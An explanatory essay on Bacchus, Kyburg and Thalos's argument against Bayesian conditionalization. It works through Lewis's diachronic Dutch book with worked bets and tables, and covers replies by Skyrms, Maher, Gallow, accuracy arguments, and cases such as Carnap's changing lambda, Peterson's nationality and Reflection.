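# Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos's Argument Against Conditionalization

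## Conditionalization and the betting argument for it

Conditionalization is the standard Bayesian rule for changing one's beliefs in response to new evidence. In *Against conditionalization*, Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1990) argued that people can break the rule and still be reasonable. They claimed that the best-known argument for it, which relies on bets that a rule-breaker is bound to lose, does not work.

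Fahiem Bacchus was a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, Henry Kyburg held posts in both philosophy and computer science at the University of Rochester, and Mariam Thalos was a philosopher. Kyburg had already developed a rival theory in which a probability is an interval rather than a single number. For example, a person's evidence about a coin might support nothing more precise than a probability of heads between 0.45 and 0.55.

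*Against Conditionalization* went through at least two drafts at Rochester. In the first, Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1988) called conditionalization "by no means the only rational method of updating belief". The second draft (Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos 1989) keeps that sentence and is close to the text that the journal *Synthese* printed a year later.

### Credences and how they change

Bayesians describe a state of belief with credences, which are degrees of belief in propositions, given as numbers from 0 to 1. Credences are coherent if they obey the probability axioms: no credence is below 0, a tautology has credence 1, and if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences.

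The conditional probability of A given E, written P(A|E), is the probability of A and E together divided by the probability of E. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 that the barometer will fall overnight (E) and credence 0.4 that it will fall and rain will follow (A and E). Their P(A|E) is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Conditionalization is the rule that someone who learns exactly E should set their new credence in A equal to their old P(A|E). If this person wakes to a fallen barometer and learns nothing else relevant, their credence in rain should become 0.8. Conditionalizing gives probability zero to every possibility in which E is false and scales up the rest in proportion.

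Coherence alone does not require conditionalization, as Bacchus and colleagues show with a small case. Someone has credence 0.30 in S and 0.15 in S-and-T, and then learns that T is true. Their credence in T goes to 1. Coherence now requires their credences in S and S-and-T to be equal, but it does not fix the value. The new credence in S could be 0.75, although conditionalization would make it 0.5 (which implies that the credence in T began at 0.30). The axioms allow either value because they constrain only credences held at the same time, not how credences change over time.

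Kyburg had made this complaint for years. In *Coherence*, the philosopher of science Brian Skyrms quotes him as saying in 1978 that, on the subjective theory, a person's past beliefs are irrelevant to whether the present ones are rational, so the theory has no basis for demanding that anyone learn by Bayes's theorem. Ian Hacking had made a similar point in 1967 and thought that no betting argument could supply that basis. The founders of the theory, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, had both endorsed conditionalization (Ramsey used the word "obviously"), but neither gave an explicit betting argument for it.

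Hilary Putnam hinted in the 1960s that such an argument existed. David Lewis thought it was common knowledge but could not find it in print, so he reconstructed it for a course handout in 1972. He showed the handout to Paul Teller, who published the argument in 1973 with full credit, also in *Synthese*. Lewis's own text, *Why conditionalize?*, was not published until the end of the 1990s. Bacchus and colleagues wrote before then, so they call the construction Teller's, although the bets are Lewis's.

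### From one-day bets to two-day bets

The argument extends an older one for the probability axioms, which treats a credence as a price. Someone with credence 0.4 in A regards 40 cents as fair for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, and will buy or sell at that price. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's credences, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. In Skyrms's example, a dealer values a pound of gold if Stewball wins the race at one ounce, a pound if Molly wins at one ounce, and a pound if either wins at four ounces. A customer buys the two single contracts for two ounces, sells the dealer the joint contract for four, and keeps two ounces whichever horse wins, because the payouts cancel. The dealer's prices violate the addition axiom. Any credences that violate the axioms allow a Dutch book, and John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved in 1955 that credences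 satisfying the axioms do not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* recounts.

The same reasoning covers conditional bets. A conditional bet on rain is a ticket that pays $1 if the barometer falls and it rains, and refunds its price, x, if the barometer does not fall. This ticket combines two ordinary ones. The first pays $1 if A and E, and is worth 40 cents to our agent. The second pays x if not-E, and is worth half of x. So x must equal 0.40 plus 0.5x, which makes it 80 cents, the value of P(A|E). Skyrms credits this argument to de Finetti, while Bacchus and colleagues credit it to Ramsey. The argument does not close Kyburg's gap, because it concerns only prices posted on a single day.

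Lewis saw a second way to place that conditional bet. Instead of buying the refundable ticket today, a bettor can wait to see whether the barometer falls and, if it does, buy a plain ticket on rain at whatever price the agent then thinks fair. If the agent plans to charge something other than 80 cents, they have put two prices on effectively the same bet. A bookie can then sell at the high price and buy at the low one. Because the trades happen at different times, the result is called a Dutch strategy, or a diachronic Dutch book.

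Say the agent plans to hold credence 0.6 in rain after a fall in the barometer, not 0.8. On the first day the bookie sells the agent three tickets, each at the agent's own fair price:

1. $1 if A and E, for $0.40.
2. $0.80 if not-E, for $0.40.
3. $0.20 if E, for $0.10.

The agent has now paid $0.90. The first two tickets together make up the refundable bet on rain at 80 cents. The third is a side bet on E, and its stake is the difference between 0.8 and 0.6.

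If the barometer does not fall, the second ticket pays $0.80, the other two are worthless, and the agent has lost 10 cents. If it does fall, the third ticket pays $0.20, and the first now pays $1 if it rains. The bookie offers to buy a $1 bet on rain from the agent for $0.60. This price is fair by the agent's new credence, so the agent sells. Rain then makes no difference to the agent's total, since whatever the agent collects on the first ticket goes to the bookie. The agent has received $0.80 after spending $0.90, and has again lost 10 cents.

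| | Paid for the three tickets | Received on them | Received for the bet sold on day two | Paid out on that bet | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barometer falls, rain | $0.90 | $1.20 | $0.60 | $1.00 | −$0.10 |
| Barometer falls, no rain | $0.90 | $0.20 | $0.60 | $0 | −$0.10 |
| Barometer does not fall | $0.90 | $0.80 | no trade | no trade | −$0.10 |

The side bet spreads the loss across both outcomes. Without it, the agent would break even if the barometer stayed up and lose 20 cents if it fell, which is a bad prospect but not a certain loss.

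In the general case, let d be P(A|E) minus the planned credence. The three tickets together cost P(A|E) + d × P(E). If E is false, the agent gets back P(A|E). If E is true, the agent gets d from the side bet and P(A|E) − d from the sale, for a total of P(A|E). The agent therefore loses d × P(E) either way, which here is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 cents. If the planned credence is higher than P(A|E), the bookie reverses the direction of every trade. Bacchus and colleagues mistakenly give the loss when E is true as d × P(A|E), which would be 16 cents here, but their criticism does not depend on this figure. The bookie needs to know only the agent's credences and plan.

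### What the theorem assumes

Skyrms (1993) gives the clearest statement of the argument in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*. He tests an agent's current credences and updating rule together for coherence over time. An updating rule is a plan, fixed in advance, that assigns new credences for each thing the agent might learn. Lewis's theorem is that such a pair avoids every Dutch strategy only if the current credences are coherent and the rule is conditionalization.

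The argument depends largely on the agent having a plan for updating. Someone with no updating rule might see the barometer fall, think it over, and end up with a credence of 0.6. The bookie cannot trap this person, because on the first day the bookie could not tell whether to buy or sell. Bas van Fraassen drew attention to this, and Skyrms agrees that the proof "does not show that one must have an updating rule". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an agent who is merely likely to depart from conditionalization in a particular way can still be vulnerable, since the bookie can make a further bet that pays if the agent does not depart in that way. But this requires the agent to have a definite credence about whether they will do so, and Lewis's argument does not show that everyone must have one.

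The starting credences must also be definite, and Bacchus and colleagues doubt that they often are. Suppose a scientist is sure that evidence E has probability 0.9 if hypothesis H is true and 0.1 if it is false. With a starting credence of 0.5 in H, conditionalizing on E gives 0.9. With a starting credence of 0.1, it gives 0.5. Starting credences in hypotheses are notoriously unstable, and estimates of how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false often are too. Unless the old credences are settled, the rule does not constrain the new ones, because a person whose new credence looks wrong can say that the old ones needed correcting, and with the corrected figures the change counts as conditionalization.

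The possible pieces of evidence must also form a partition, a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. In Lewis's setting the set is finite and each member has positive probability. J. Dmitri Gallow showed in 2019 that without a partition, even agents who conditionalize can be made to lose money for certain. In a simple case of this kind, an agent knows that at least one of two coins landed heads, and gives credence 1/3 to each of the three remaining possibilities. The agent is about to learn either that the first coin landed heads or that the second did, and nothing more. These propositions don't form a partition, since both may be true. Conditionalizing on either one raises the credence in two heads from 1/3 to 1/2. So a bookie can buy a $1 bet on two heads from the agent for 33 cents today and sell it back for 50 cents tomorrow. One can repair the example by describing the evidence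 more fully, as "someone told me about the first coin", which excludes being told about the second. It is less clear whether such a repair is always available. If it is not, Lewis's argument supports a narrower rule than the one Bayesians usually state.

Finally, the agent must be willing to trade on both days, on either side of any bet, at prices equal to its current credences, and must value each dollar the same however many it has won or lost. Bacchus and colleagues object most strongly to this willingness, arguing that an agent who can see where the bets lead would never make them. McNamara and Zhang argue that the Dutch book argument also has a hidden assumption. Without it, they say, some intuitive credences about "if" sentences that appear to conflict with conditionalization may escape the Dutch book.

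### The converse

Avoiding a sure loss would be a poor reason to adopt conditionalization if conditionalizers faced one too. Skyrms proved in 1987 that, under Lewis's assumptions, they do not. His proof uses the refundable ticket again. When a conditionalizer learns E, the price of a bet on A becomes the old P(A|E). The bookie could have bought or sold the same bet at that price the day before, with a refund if E turned out false, and so gains nothing by waiting. Any combination of payoffs that a two-day strategy can achieve against a conditionalizer can therefore be achieved with bets placed entirely on the first day, and no set of first-day bets guarantees a profit against coherent credences. In the barometer example, the gap d is zero if the agent plans to move to 0.8. The side bet then disappears, the bookie buys back the bet on rain at its original price, and both break even.

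Together the two results show that conditionalization is the only updating rule that is safe from a sure loss in Lewis's setting. Michael Rescorla, in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, extends both to evidence whose prior probability was zero, such as the exact value of a continuous quantity, where the ratio that defines P(A|E) would require dividing by zero. He also separates the mathematical theorem from the philosophical argument based on it. The argument needs the further premise that an agent open to such a loss is irrational, and it is not obvious why being open to a betting loss should count against the agent's beliefs.

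## Would a rational agent accept the losing bets?

The agent in the barometer example loses 10 cents only if they accept every trade the bookie proposes. Bacchus and colleagues doubt that a reasonable person would do so. They also think that if someone did, the loss would show that the person bet badly but nothing about their beliefs. Most of their complaints also apply to the one-day argument for the probability axioms, which they discuss first.

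### What the agent has to be like

According to Bacchus and colleagues, even someone who cares only about money would not take either side of a bet at a price equal to their credence, because the money staked earns nothing until the bet is settled. With interest at 5 percent, someone with credence 0.5 in a claim that will be settled in a year should pay at most 47.6 cents for a $1 ticket on it, and the same for a ticket on its negation. These prices add up to about 95 cents, so they would violate the probability axioms if they were credences. The parties can easily avoid this problem by agreeing to pay for the tickets on the day of settlement, but it still shows that a price can differ from a credence for a good reason.

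An agent may also have no exact credence for the price to match. People who consider how confident they are that it will rain tomorrow do not find a precise number, and if they are forced to name one, it mostly reflects the pressure to answer. Kyburg's intervals are easier to elicit, since most people can more easily name odds they would refuse than odds at which they would take either side.

Intervals also give the two-day bookie fewer chances to profit. Suppose the agent will pay at most 70 cents today for the refundable ticket on rain and will sell it for no less than 90. If the barometer falls, the agent plans to pay at most 55 cents for a plain ticket and sell it for no less than 75. The middle of the range has dropped from 80 cents to 65, but a bookie who sells at 70 and buys back at 75 loses money.

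The theorem applies only if someone compels the agent to post exact odds and take all bets at those odds. Bacchus and colleagues grant that such an agent should post coherent odds to guard against a clever opponent. But they doubt that rationality requires this precaution, which they think smacks "more of paranoia than rationality". They imagine a bookmaker whose credence in some claim lies between 0.3 and 0.4, and who knows that hardly anyone bets against it. The bookmaker can offer even money and expect a profit, since nearly every customer will pay 50 cents for a ticket worth at most 40.

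An agent who is exposed to a sure loss is also exposed to a sure gain. If the bookie reverses every trade in the barometer example, the agent makes 10 cents whatever happens. The philosopher Alan Hájek used this to construct a parody, the "Czech Book Argument", which concludes that people ought to violate the axioms. His remedy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to assume that agents accept favorable bets as well as exactly fair ones. Coherent agents can then make sure gains too, and only incoherent agents are open to sure losses.

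### Refusing a sure loss

Someone who stakes $2 to win $1 on heads, and does the same on tails, will lose a dollar however the coin lands. Bacchus and colleagues point out that this follows by deductive logic, whether or not the coin is fair. People who would rather not lose can therefore consider the bets together and decline them, whatever their credences are.

In *Why conditionalize?*, Lewis argued that the bets reveal two contradictory opinions about the value of a single transaction, and that holding contradictory opinions is irrational whether or not anyone profits from it.

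This is a good reply in the one-day case, where the agent quotes two prices for the same thing at the same time, but it is less clearly right over two days. On the first day our agent values the refundable ticket at 80 cents and expects to value a plain ticket at 60 cents if the barometer falls. The second figure reflects a credence the agent expects to have later. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, it is not the agent's present conditional probability. If the 0.6 is only a forecast, there is no contradiction, because people can predict a change of mind without agreeing with it. Lewis's charge holds if planning to move to 0.6 expresses the agent's present view of what a falling barometer would show about rain, because the agent then has two answers to one question.

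### Carnap's changing lambda

Bacchus and colleagues illustrate their point with Rudolf Carnap, who in 1952 described a family of rules for predicting from a sample. If *s* objects have been examined and *m* of them had a certain property, the credence that the next one will have it is

(*m* + *r*λ) / (*s* + λ).

Here *r* is the property's "relative width", the share of the basic kinds in the language that have the property. The parameter λ (lambda) sets how much weight this share gets relative to experience. At λ = 0 the credence equals the observed frequency, and as λ goes to infinity the observations stop mattering. Carnap thought the square root of *s* was a value of λ well worth considering. But λ would then grow with the sample, and changing λ amounts to changing one's prior probabilities, so Carnap would not be conditionalizing.

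Suppose Carnap has examined four objects, two of which had property P, and *r* is 1/4. Then λ is 2, and his credence that the fifth object will have P is 2.5/6, or 0.417. With λ held at 2, his credence that the sixth will have P if the fifth does is 3.5/7, or 0.500. But once he sees that the fifth object has P, λ rises to about 2.236, and his credence that the sixth will have P is 0.492.

Bacchus and colleagues set out a Dutch book against Carnap, but the bets as printed do not guarantee a loss. The bookie sells Carnap two $1 bets, one for $0.208 that the fifth and sixth objects both have P, and one for $0.583 that the fifth lacks P. If the fifth has P, the bookie buys back the first bet for $0.492, and Carnap loses 30 cents. If the fifth lacks P, Carnap collects $1 after paying about $0.79, and gains 21 cents.

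The following correction is this report's, not Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos's. The second bet should have a stake of $0.50, which lowers its price to $0.292. Carnap also needs to buy Lewis's third bet, which costs $0.0034 and pays $0.0082 if the fifth object has P. The three bets cost $0.5034 in total and Carnap gets back $0.50 in either case, so he is sure to lose about a third of a cent.

The slip does not damage their conclusion. Carnap has a definite plan, so a bookie would know which way to trade. But it seems wrong to call Carnap irrational for letting experience shape his inductive method. They add that bets made together should all be priced with the same λ, and that Carnap never promised to post future odds by conditionalizing today's.

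### Seeing the bets coming

Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, argued that someone like Carnap who knew the bookie's plan would not make the first trades, and credited the point to the philosopher Isaac Levi. In the barometer example, the agent knows on the first day that they will sell a ticket on rain for 60 cents if the barometer falls. Buying the three tickets therefore leads to a loss of 10 cents whatever happens, while declining them seems to lead to neither gain nor loss, so an agent who looks ahead will decline.

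Maher holds that declining the bets is consistent with the agent's credences. Someone with credence 0.5 in rain can sensibly refuse an even-money bet if the winnings will be taxed and the losses are not deductible. The bookie's later offer works like the tax. If the agent is unsure whether the bookie will come back, accepting the first bets may be reasonable. But then the loss is no longer certain, and it is not irrational to risk a loss for the sake of a gain.

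Maher's main target was the parallel argument for Reflection, the principle that one should now defer to one's future credences. In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla (2016) notes that some authors find Reflection so implausible that they think two-day betting arguments in general must be flawed.

Skyrms replied in 1993. In Lewis's theorem the agent posts prices and honors them, so refusing is not an option. But suppose it is. Skyrms noticed that Maher's calculation assumes the bookie goes home after being turned down. The bookie can instead return on the second day and, if the barometer has fallen, offer 60 cents for a ticket on rain. The agent will think this fair and sell. The agent's results are then as follows:

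| | First-day credence | Accepts the first bets | Refuses them, then sells on day two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barometer falls, rain | 0.4 | −$0.10 | −$0.40 |
| Barometer falls, no rain | 0.1 | −$0.10 | +$0.60 |
| Barometer does not fall | 0.5 | −$0.10 | $0 |
| Expected result on day one | | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

By the agent's own first-day credences, refusing is no better than accepting. If the bookie pays the agent an extra cent on each trade, accepting is better, because it involves three or four trades and refusing involves at most one. The agent will then knowingly accept the sure loss. The bookie also has a good reason to return. If the bookie started with the same credences and conditionalizes, a ticket on rain will be worth 80 cents to them after a fall, and they can buy it for 60.

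So foresight alone does not rescue the agent, but it does change the criticism. The agent who refuses no longer faces a sure loss, and might even end up 60 cents ahead, but still faces an expected loss, calculated with the first-day credences. Those credences are a fair standard for someone choosing a plan on the first day, because they are the only ones the person has. The expected loss is a much weaker criticism of someone who has already seen the barometer, changed their mind, and now thinks 60 cents is the right price. Skyrms's answer also depends on the agent being willing to trade on the second day, which is part of what Bacchus and colleagues dispute.

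Skyrms granted that the proof does not oblige anyone to have an updating rule. He also agreed with Maher that rationality does not require coherence over time if the consequences of maintaining it are bad enough.

Maher gives an example of such a cost. You can bet on a coin toss, winning $1 if you are right and losing $2 if you are wrong. Persi, who is about to toss the coin, will tell you how it will land. You think there is a 90 percent chance that he knows, but he is so persuasive that talking to him would make you certain he was right, whereas conditionalizing would raise your credence only to 0.9. Talking to him still has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2, or 70 cents, while without the conversation you would not bet. The overconfidence earns you nothing, since you would make the same bet with a credence of 0.9, but you cannot get Persi's information without it.

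### Changing the prices instead of the plan

Lewis's theorem applies to the current credences and the updating rule together. Bacchus and colleagues observe that an agent who finds the two in conflict could therefore just as well revise the credences. Our agent can keep the plan of moving to 0.6 and lower the credence in a fall followed by rain from 0.4 to 0.3. P(A|E) is then 0.6, as the plan requires, and there is no longer a Dutch strategy against the agent.

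Carnap can avoid the losing bets in the same way. If he prices the bet that both objects have P at 20.5 cents instead of 20.8, his conditional credence becomes 0.492, and he can let λ grow with the sample and still conditionalize. But the order of the observations then affects his credences. A fifth object with P followed by a sixth without it gets credence 0.212, while the reverse order gets 0.206. With λ fixed, the two are equal.

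Skyrms finds this way of restoring coherence "a little odd", because revising the earlier credences is itself a change of belief that no evidence prompted. He asks whether Ulysses, who expected the Sirens' song to convince him that it was safe to sail toward them, should have become certain in advance that it would be safe if he heard the song. Clearly he should not, because he had no evidence for that change. The bets do not show this, since they would no longer guarantee a loss if he changed either his earlier credences or the later ones he expected to have.

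They also don't apply to changes of belief that nobody planned. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, describes an agent who buys a $1 bet on a claim for 60 cents, receives evidence against it, and then buys a $1 bet on its negation for 60 cents. The agent is certain to lose 20 cents, but has done nothing wrong. No bookie could have counted on this result, because the evidence might have gone the other way. The same goes for van Fraassen's agent, who settles on a new credence only after the evidence arrives.

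Lewis replied that being unpredictable in this way is another kind of irrationality. He may be right, but the claim needs its own argument because, as Gallow notes, even a person who picks new credences at random is safe from the bookie. Unpredictable changes also need not be arbitrary. Maher gives the case of someone who works out in their head that the square root of 289 is 17. Their credence rises sharply although they have received no new evidence, and it would be absurd to call the calculation irrational. Van Fraassen thought that deliberating about evidence could bring similar unpredictable insights. Maher proposes to count the insight as part of what the person learned, so that the change does not violate conditionalization. But if whatever changes a person's credences counts as something learned, conditionalization forbids much less.

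Gallow's work on evidence that does not form a partition raises a different problem. Suppose you are about to enter a room containing a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and you give each credence 1/3. Consider three versions of you:

- Ann will learn the object's color.
- Cal will learn its shape.
- Bea will learn either that it is green or that it is spherical, and nothing more.

Ann's possible evidence forms a partition, and so does Cal's. To be safe from a Dutch strategy, Ann must conditionalize if she learns "green", and Cal must conditionalize if he learns "spherical". Doing so raises each one's credence in a green sphere to 1/2. The usual statement of conditionalization implies that the right response to evidence depends only on one's earlier credences and the evidence received. If so, Bea must respond as Ann and Cal do. Her credence in a green sphere will then rise whichever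 thing she learns, so a bookie can exploit her, as in the case of the two coins.

So if situations like Bea's are possible, either conditionalization is sometimes wrong or a rational agent can be open to a Dutch strategy. Lewis would have denied that such situations are possible for an ideal agent, whose evidence describes all of their experience in full detail. Gallow answers that people who look up at the night sky do not learn exactly how many stars they can see, and that they are not irrational for failing to respond to evidence they did not get. This seems right for people, and if it is, defenders of the betting argument have to restrict conditionalization to cases where the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, which leaves open what Bea should believe.

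### From bets to beliefs

Bacchus and colleagues argue that even if every difficulty about the bets were solved, nothing would follow about belief. A Dutch book shows only that certain odds are bad ones to post. A conclusion about credences would also require that people must believe in accordance with the odds they post, which Bacchus and colleagues think verges on nonsense. They find it much more plausible that people should post odds in accordance with their beliefs, but this does not help, because losing money is a fault in the betting rather than the belief.

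The odds an agent posts can differ from the agent's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an agent who must post odds on a statement that is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. Any price strictly between $0 and $1 exposes the agent to a sure loss, so it may be wise to post $0 or $1, even though the agent's evidence may support a credence between 0 and 1.

One way around the objection is to judge credences by how close they come to the truth rather than by monetary losses. Easwaran and Stern's *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence* gives an overview of these accuracy arguments. A common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between a credence and the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false.

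Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that conditionalizing has the best expected accuracy by the agent's current credences. The result covers the Brier score and any other measure by which every coherent agent expects their own credences to do better than any alternative. It assumes that the agent will learn exactly one member of a partition. In the barometer example, the agent thinks rain has probability 0.8 if the barometer falls. Planning to hold 0.6 in that case has an expected Brier score of 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6², or 0.20, where lower is better. Planning to hold 0.8 has an expected score of 0.16, which is the lowest possible.

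R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew proved a stronger result in 2020, which does not rely on the agent's expectations. They add the inaccuracy of the agent's starting credences to that of the later ones. If the starting credences and the plan for updating them together violate conditionalization, some other pair of starting credences and plan has a lower total inaccuracy in every possible case. If the agent is coherent and plans to conditionalize, no other pair has a lower total in every case.

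Our agent starts with credences of 0.4 in a fall with rain, 0.1 in a fall without rain and 0.5 in no fall, and plans to move to 0.6 in rain after a fall. Compare someone who starts with 0.355, 0.155 and 0.49, and who plans to conditionalize, which means moving to 0.696. The totals below add the Brier scores for the three starting credences and, if the barometer falls, for the later credence in rain:

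| | Our agent | The conditionalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Barometer falls, rain | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Barometer falls, no rain | 1.58 | 1.56 |
| Barometer does not fall | 0.42 | 0.41 |

The conditionalizer is closer to the truth in all three cases, and this comparison doesn't involve bets. It therefore answers the complaint that bets have no bearing on belief, at least for anyone who accepts this way of measuring accuracy. Easwaran and Stern caution that accuracy arguments spanning two times rely on assumptions that are less standard than those behind arguments about credences held at one time.

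The accuracy arguments do not remove the other difficulties. The better pair in the table has different starting credences as well as a different plan, so Briggs and Pettigrew's theorem, like Lewis's, does not determine which of the two the agent should change. Greaves and Wallace's theorem favors changing the plan, but only because it uses the starting credences to evaluate plans. Both accuracy theorems also evaluate plans made before the evidence comes in, so neither applies to someone who made no plan. To criticize that person, we would need a reason why their opinion yesterday about what a falling barometer shows should still bind them today.

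## May new evidence change the weight of old evidence?

Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos see no reason to fix the weight of evidence once and for all. They think doing so is wrong, because people can learn that they have been giving a piece of evidence too much or too little weight.

Conditionalizers can change how much weight they give to a piece of evidence. Someone may treat a falling barometer as a strong sign of rain until they learn that it is broken, and then ignore it. But a conditionalizer's old credences already settle how much the barometer will count if it turns out to be broken and how much if it doesn't. The dispute is about changes in weight that the old credences did not settle, or settled differently.

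### Teller's principle and the case of Peterson

Teller's 1973 paper gives a second argument for conditionalization, which does not involve bets. It starts from a principle that Bacchus and colleagues call P: if two propositions each imply E and are equally credible, learning only E should leave them equally credible. This is appealing because either proposition implies E, so learning E seems to give no reason to prefer one to the other.

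Given enough propositions to compare, P leads to conditionalization. In the barometer example, the agent has credence 0.4 in a fall with rain and 0.1 in a fall without rain. If the agent also rolls a four-sided die unrelated to the weather, the possible results divide "fall with rain" into four cases with credence 0.1 each. Together with "fall without rain", that makes five equally credible propositions, all of which imply that the barometer falls. By P, they remain equally credible once the agent learns of the fall. Their credences must then add up to 1, so each gets 0.2, and rain gets 0.8.

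Bacchus and colleagues reject P because of cases like this one. You are sure that Peterson is a Swede or a Norwegian, with credence 0.2 that he is a Swede and 0.8 that he is a Norwegian. You also have credence 0.2 that 80 percent of Scandinavians are Swedes. You have credence 0.1 that this statistic is true and Peterson is a Swede, and credence 0.1 that it is true and he is a Norwegian. These credences are coherent.

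Now you learn that the statistic is true. Both conjunctions imply it and were equally credible, so by P they should remain equally credible, and your credence that Peterson is a Swede should be 0.5. Conditionalizing gives the same answer, since 0.1 divided by 0.2 is 0.5. But you now know that 80 percent of Scandinavians are Swedes, and you know nothing about Peterson that makes him an unusual Scandinavian. The agent in the paper therefore adopts a credence of 0.8, which Bacchus and colleagues find entirely reasonable.

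Kyburg called the step from the statistic to Peterson direct inference. If you know what proportion of a group has some property, and that an individual belongs to the group, your credence that the individual has the property should equal that proportion, provided you know nothing else that matters. If you know only that the proportion lies between 0.79 and 0.81, your credence should be that interval. Knowing that Peterson grew up in Oslo would matter, because the relevant proportion would then be the share of Swedes among Scandinavians who grew up there. Kyburg's theory consists largely of rules for choosing the right group, and Isaac Levi showed in the 1970s that these rules can conflict with conditionalization.

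A Bayesian can reply that the mistake in the Peterson case lies in the credences you had before learning the statistic. If you think that learning the statistic would justify a credence of 0.8 that Peterson is a Swede, your credences in the conjunctions should already have reflected this. Of the 0.2 you gave to the statistic, you should have given 0.16 to its conjunction with his being a Swede and 0.04 to its conjunction with his being a Norwegian. The conjunctions are then no longer equally credible, so P does not apply to them, and conditionalizing gives 0.8.

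| | Agent in the paper | Bayesian correction |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic true, Peterson a Swede | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Statistic true, Peterson a Norwegian | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Statistic false, Peterson a Swede | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Statistic false, Peterson a Norwegian | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The lower half of the table shows a drawback of the correction. If your overall credence that Peterson is a Swede is to stay at 0.2, your conditional credence that he is a Swede given that the statistic is false must also change, falling from 0.125 to 0.05. If you find 0.05 too low, you have to raise your overall credence above 0.2 instead.

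This reply works well for someone who accepted direct inference all along, because that person already had a view about what the statistic would show. It is less convincing for someone who had never considered how national statistics bear on Peterson. The Bayesian must then say that this person's earlier credences were defective, even though they were coherent and the person had no evidence against them.

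### Evidence and the means of weighing it

Bacchus and colleagues also discuss a case about a race. The details here are illustrative and are not theirs. You know that Ana ran the fastest time in the heats, and you have credence 0.6 that she will win the final. You then read that, over many years, the fastest runner in the heats has won 90 percent of finals, and you raise your credence to 0.9. It seems natural to say that you already had the evidence about Ana and have now learned how much it was worth.

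The obvious reply is that you have gained a second piece of evidence, the historical record, and that conditionalizing on both the record and Ana's time can give 0.9. The weight of the first piece has not changed. Bacchus and colleagues answer that this confuses evidence with the means of weighing it. The record concerns how heat times should count and is not another sign that Ana is fast. It would have counted against her if she had been slow.

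The Bayesian can formally treat the record as a proposition like any other, so long as you have a conditional credence for Ana's winning given that record, but you may not have had one. The reply also has a limit, because if every standard for weighing evidence were itself evidence, people would need a further standard to weigh it. A Bayesian will say that the regress stops at the credences one starts with, but then those credences fix the weight of all later evidence, which is what Bacchus and colleagues object to.

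Lewis accepted part of the complaint. In *Why conditionalize?* he presented the rule as one for ideally rational agents, and he conceded that people who fall short of the ideal should sometimes revise their beliefs after a conceptual discovery. Suppose a detective suddenly thinks of a suspect nobody had considered. An ideal agent would have thought of every suspect at the start, but the detective had no earlier credence in this suspect's guilt, and so has no old conditional credences to apply. The detective should clearly take the suspect seriously anyway.

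If Lewis is right, conditionalization and the paper's examples may both be sound, since they concern different agents. But the concession is a large one, because nobody has considered every hypothesis, and many of the changes that Bacchus and colleagues defend come from noticing something one had missed.

### Can conditionalizing repair incoherent credences?

Someone with incoherent credences is a simple example of a non-ideal agent. Bacchus and colleagues claim that such a person can never become coherent by conditionalizing. If that were true, a person who wanted to become coherent would have to violate conditionalization.

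The claim is too strong, as an example of the present text's own shows. Someone is about to draw a ball that is red, green, blue or yellow. Their credences are:

- red 0.2, green 0.3, and red or green 0.5
- blue 0.3, yellow 0.4, and blue or yellow 0.5

The second line is incoherent, since 0.3 and 0.4 add up to 0.7. The person then learns that the ball is red or green. Conditionalizing sets the credence in red to 0.4, in green to 0.6, and in every proposition about blue or yellow balls to zero. The new credences are coherent, because the evidence ruled out every proposition involved in the mistake.

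If the mistake lies among the possibilities that remain, conditionalizing preserves it. If the credence in green had been 0.4, the new credences in red and green would have been 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to 1.2. So conditionalizing repairs incoherence only when the evidence happens to rule out the affected propositions. A person who notices the mistake before the draw should correct it then, and that correction is not conditionalizing. This weaker claim is enough to show that conditionalizing cannot be the only reasonable way for actual people to change their credences.

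### Reflection

The same kind of bet that supports conditionalization also supports Reflection, a principle that most philosophers think is false. Van Fraassen argued for Reflection in 1984. It says that your credence in A, given that you will later have credence *r* in A, should be *r*. If you are certain that tomorrow you will have credence 0.7 in rain, you should have credence 0.7 now. If you are unsure what your credence will be, your credence now should be the average of your possible future credences, weighted by how likely you think each one is.

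Van Fraassen's Dutch strategy is almost identical to Lewis's, except that it replaces "the barometer falls" with "my later credence in A will be *r*". The bookie profits from the gap between *r* and the agent's present credence in A conditional on that proposition.

William Talbott's example shows why this is a problem. You are eating spaghetti tonight, with credence 0.99 that you are. In a year you will remember only that you eat spaghetti about one night in ten, so your credence that you had it tonight will be 0.1. By Reflection, your credence should be 0.1 now. If it stays at 0.99, a bookie can sell you a ticket for 99 cents tonight that pays $1 if you are eating spaghetti, and buy it back for 10 cents next year. You are sure to lose 89 cents, even though you have no reason to doubt that you are eating spaghetti.

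Your credence next year will violate conditionalization, because you will have learned nothing that counts against your having eaten spaghetti. But it is hard to call you irrational for having an ordinary memory, or for basing your credence on your usual habits once you have forgotten.

In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) collects several other counterexamples. In one from David Christensen, you are about to take a drug that will make you 99 percent confident that you can fly by flapping your arms, but this gives you no reason to think so now. In another, from Frank Arntzenius, monks toss a coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the trip with false ones of the mountains. The coin sends you by the mountains, and on the way you are certain of your route. After you arrive, you will have credence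 1/2 that you came that way, because you would have the same memories if you had come by sea.

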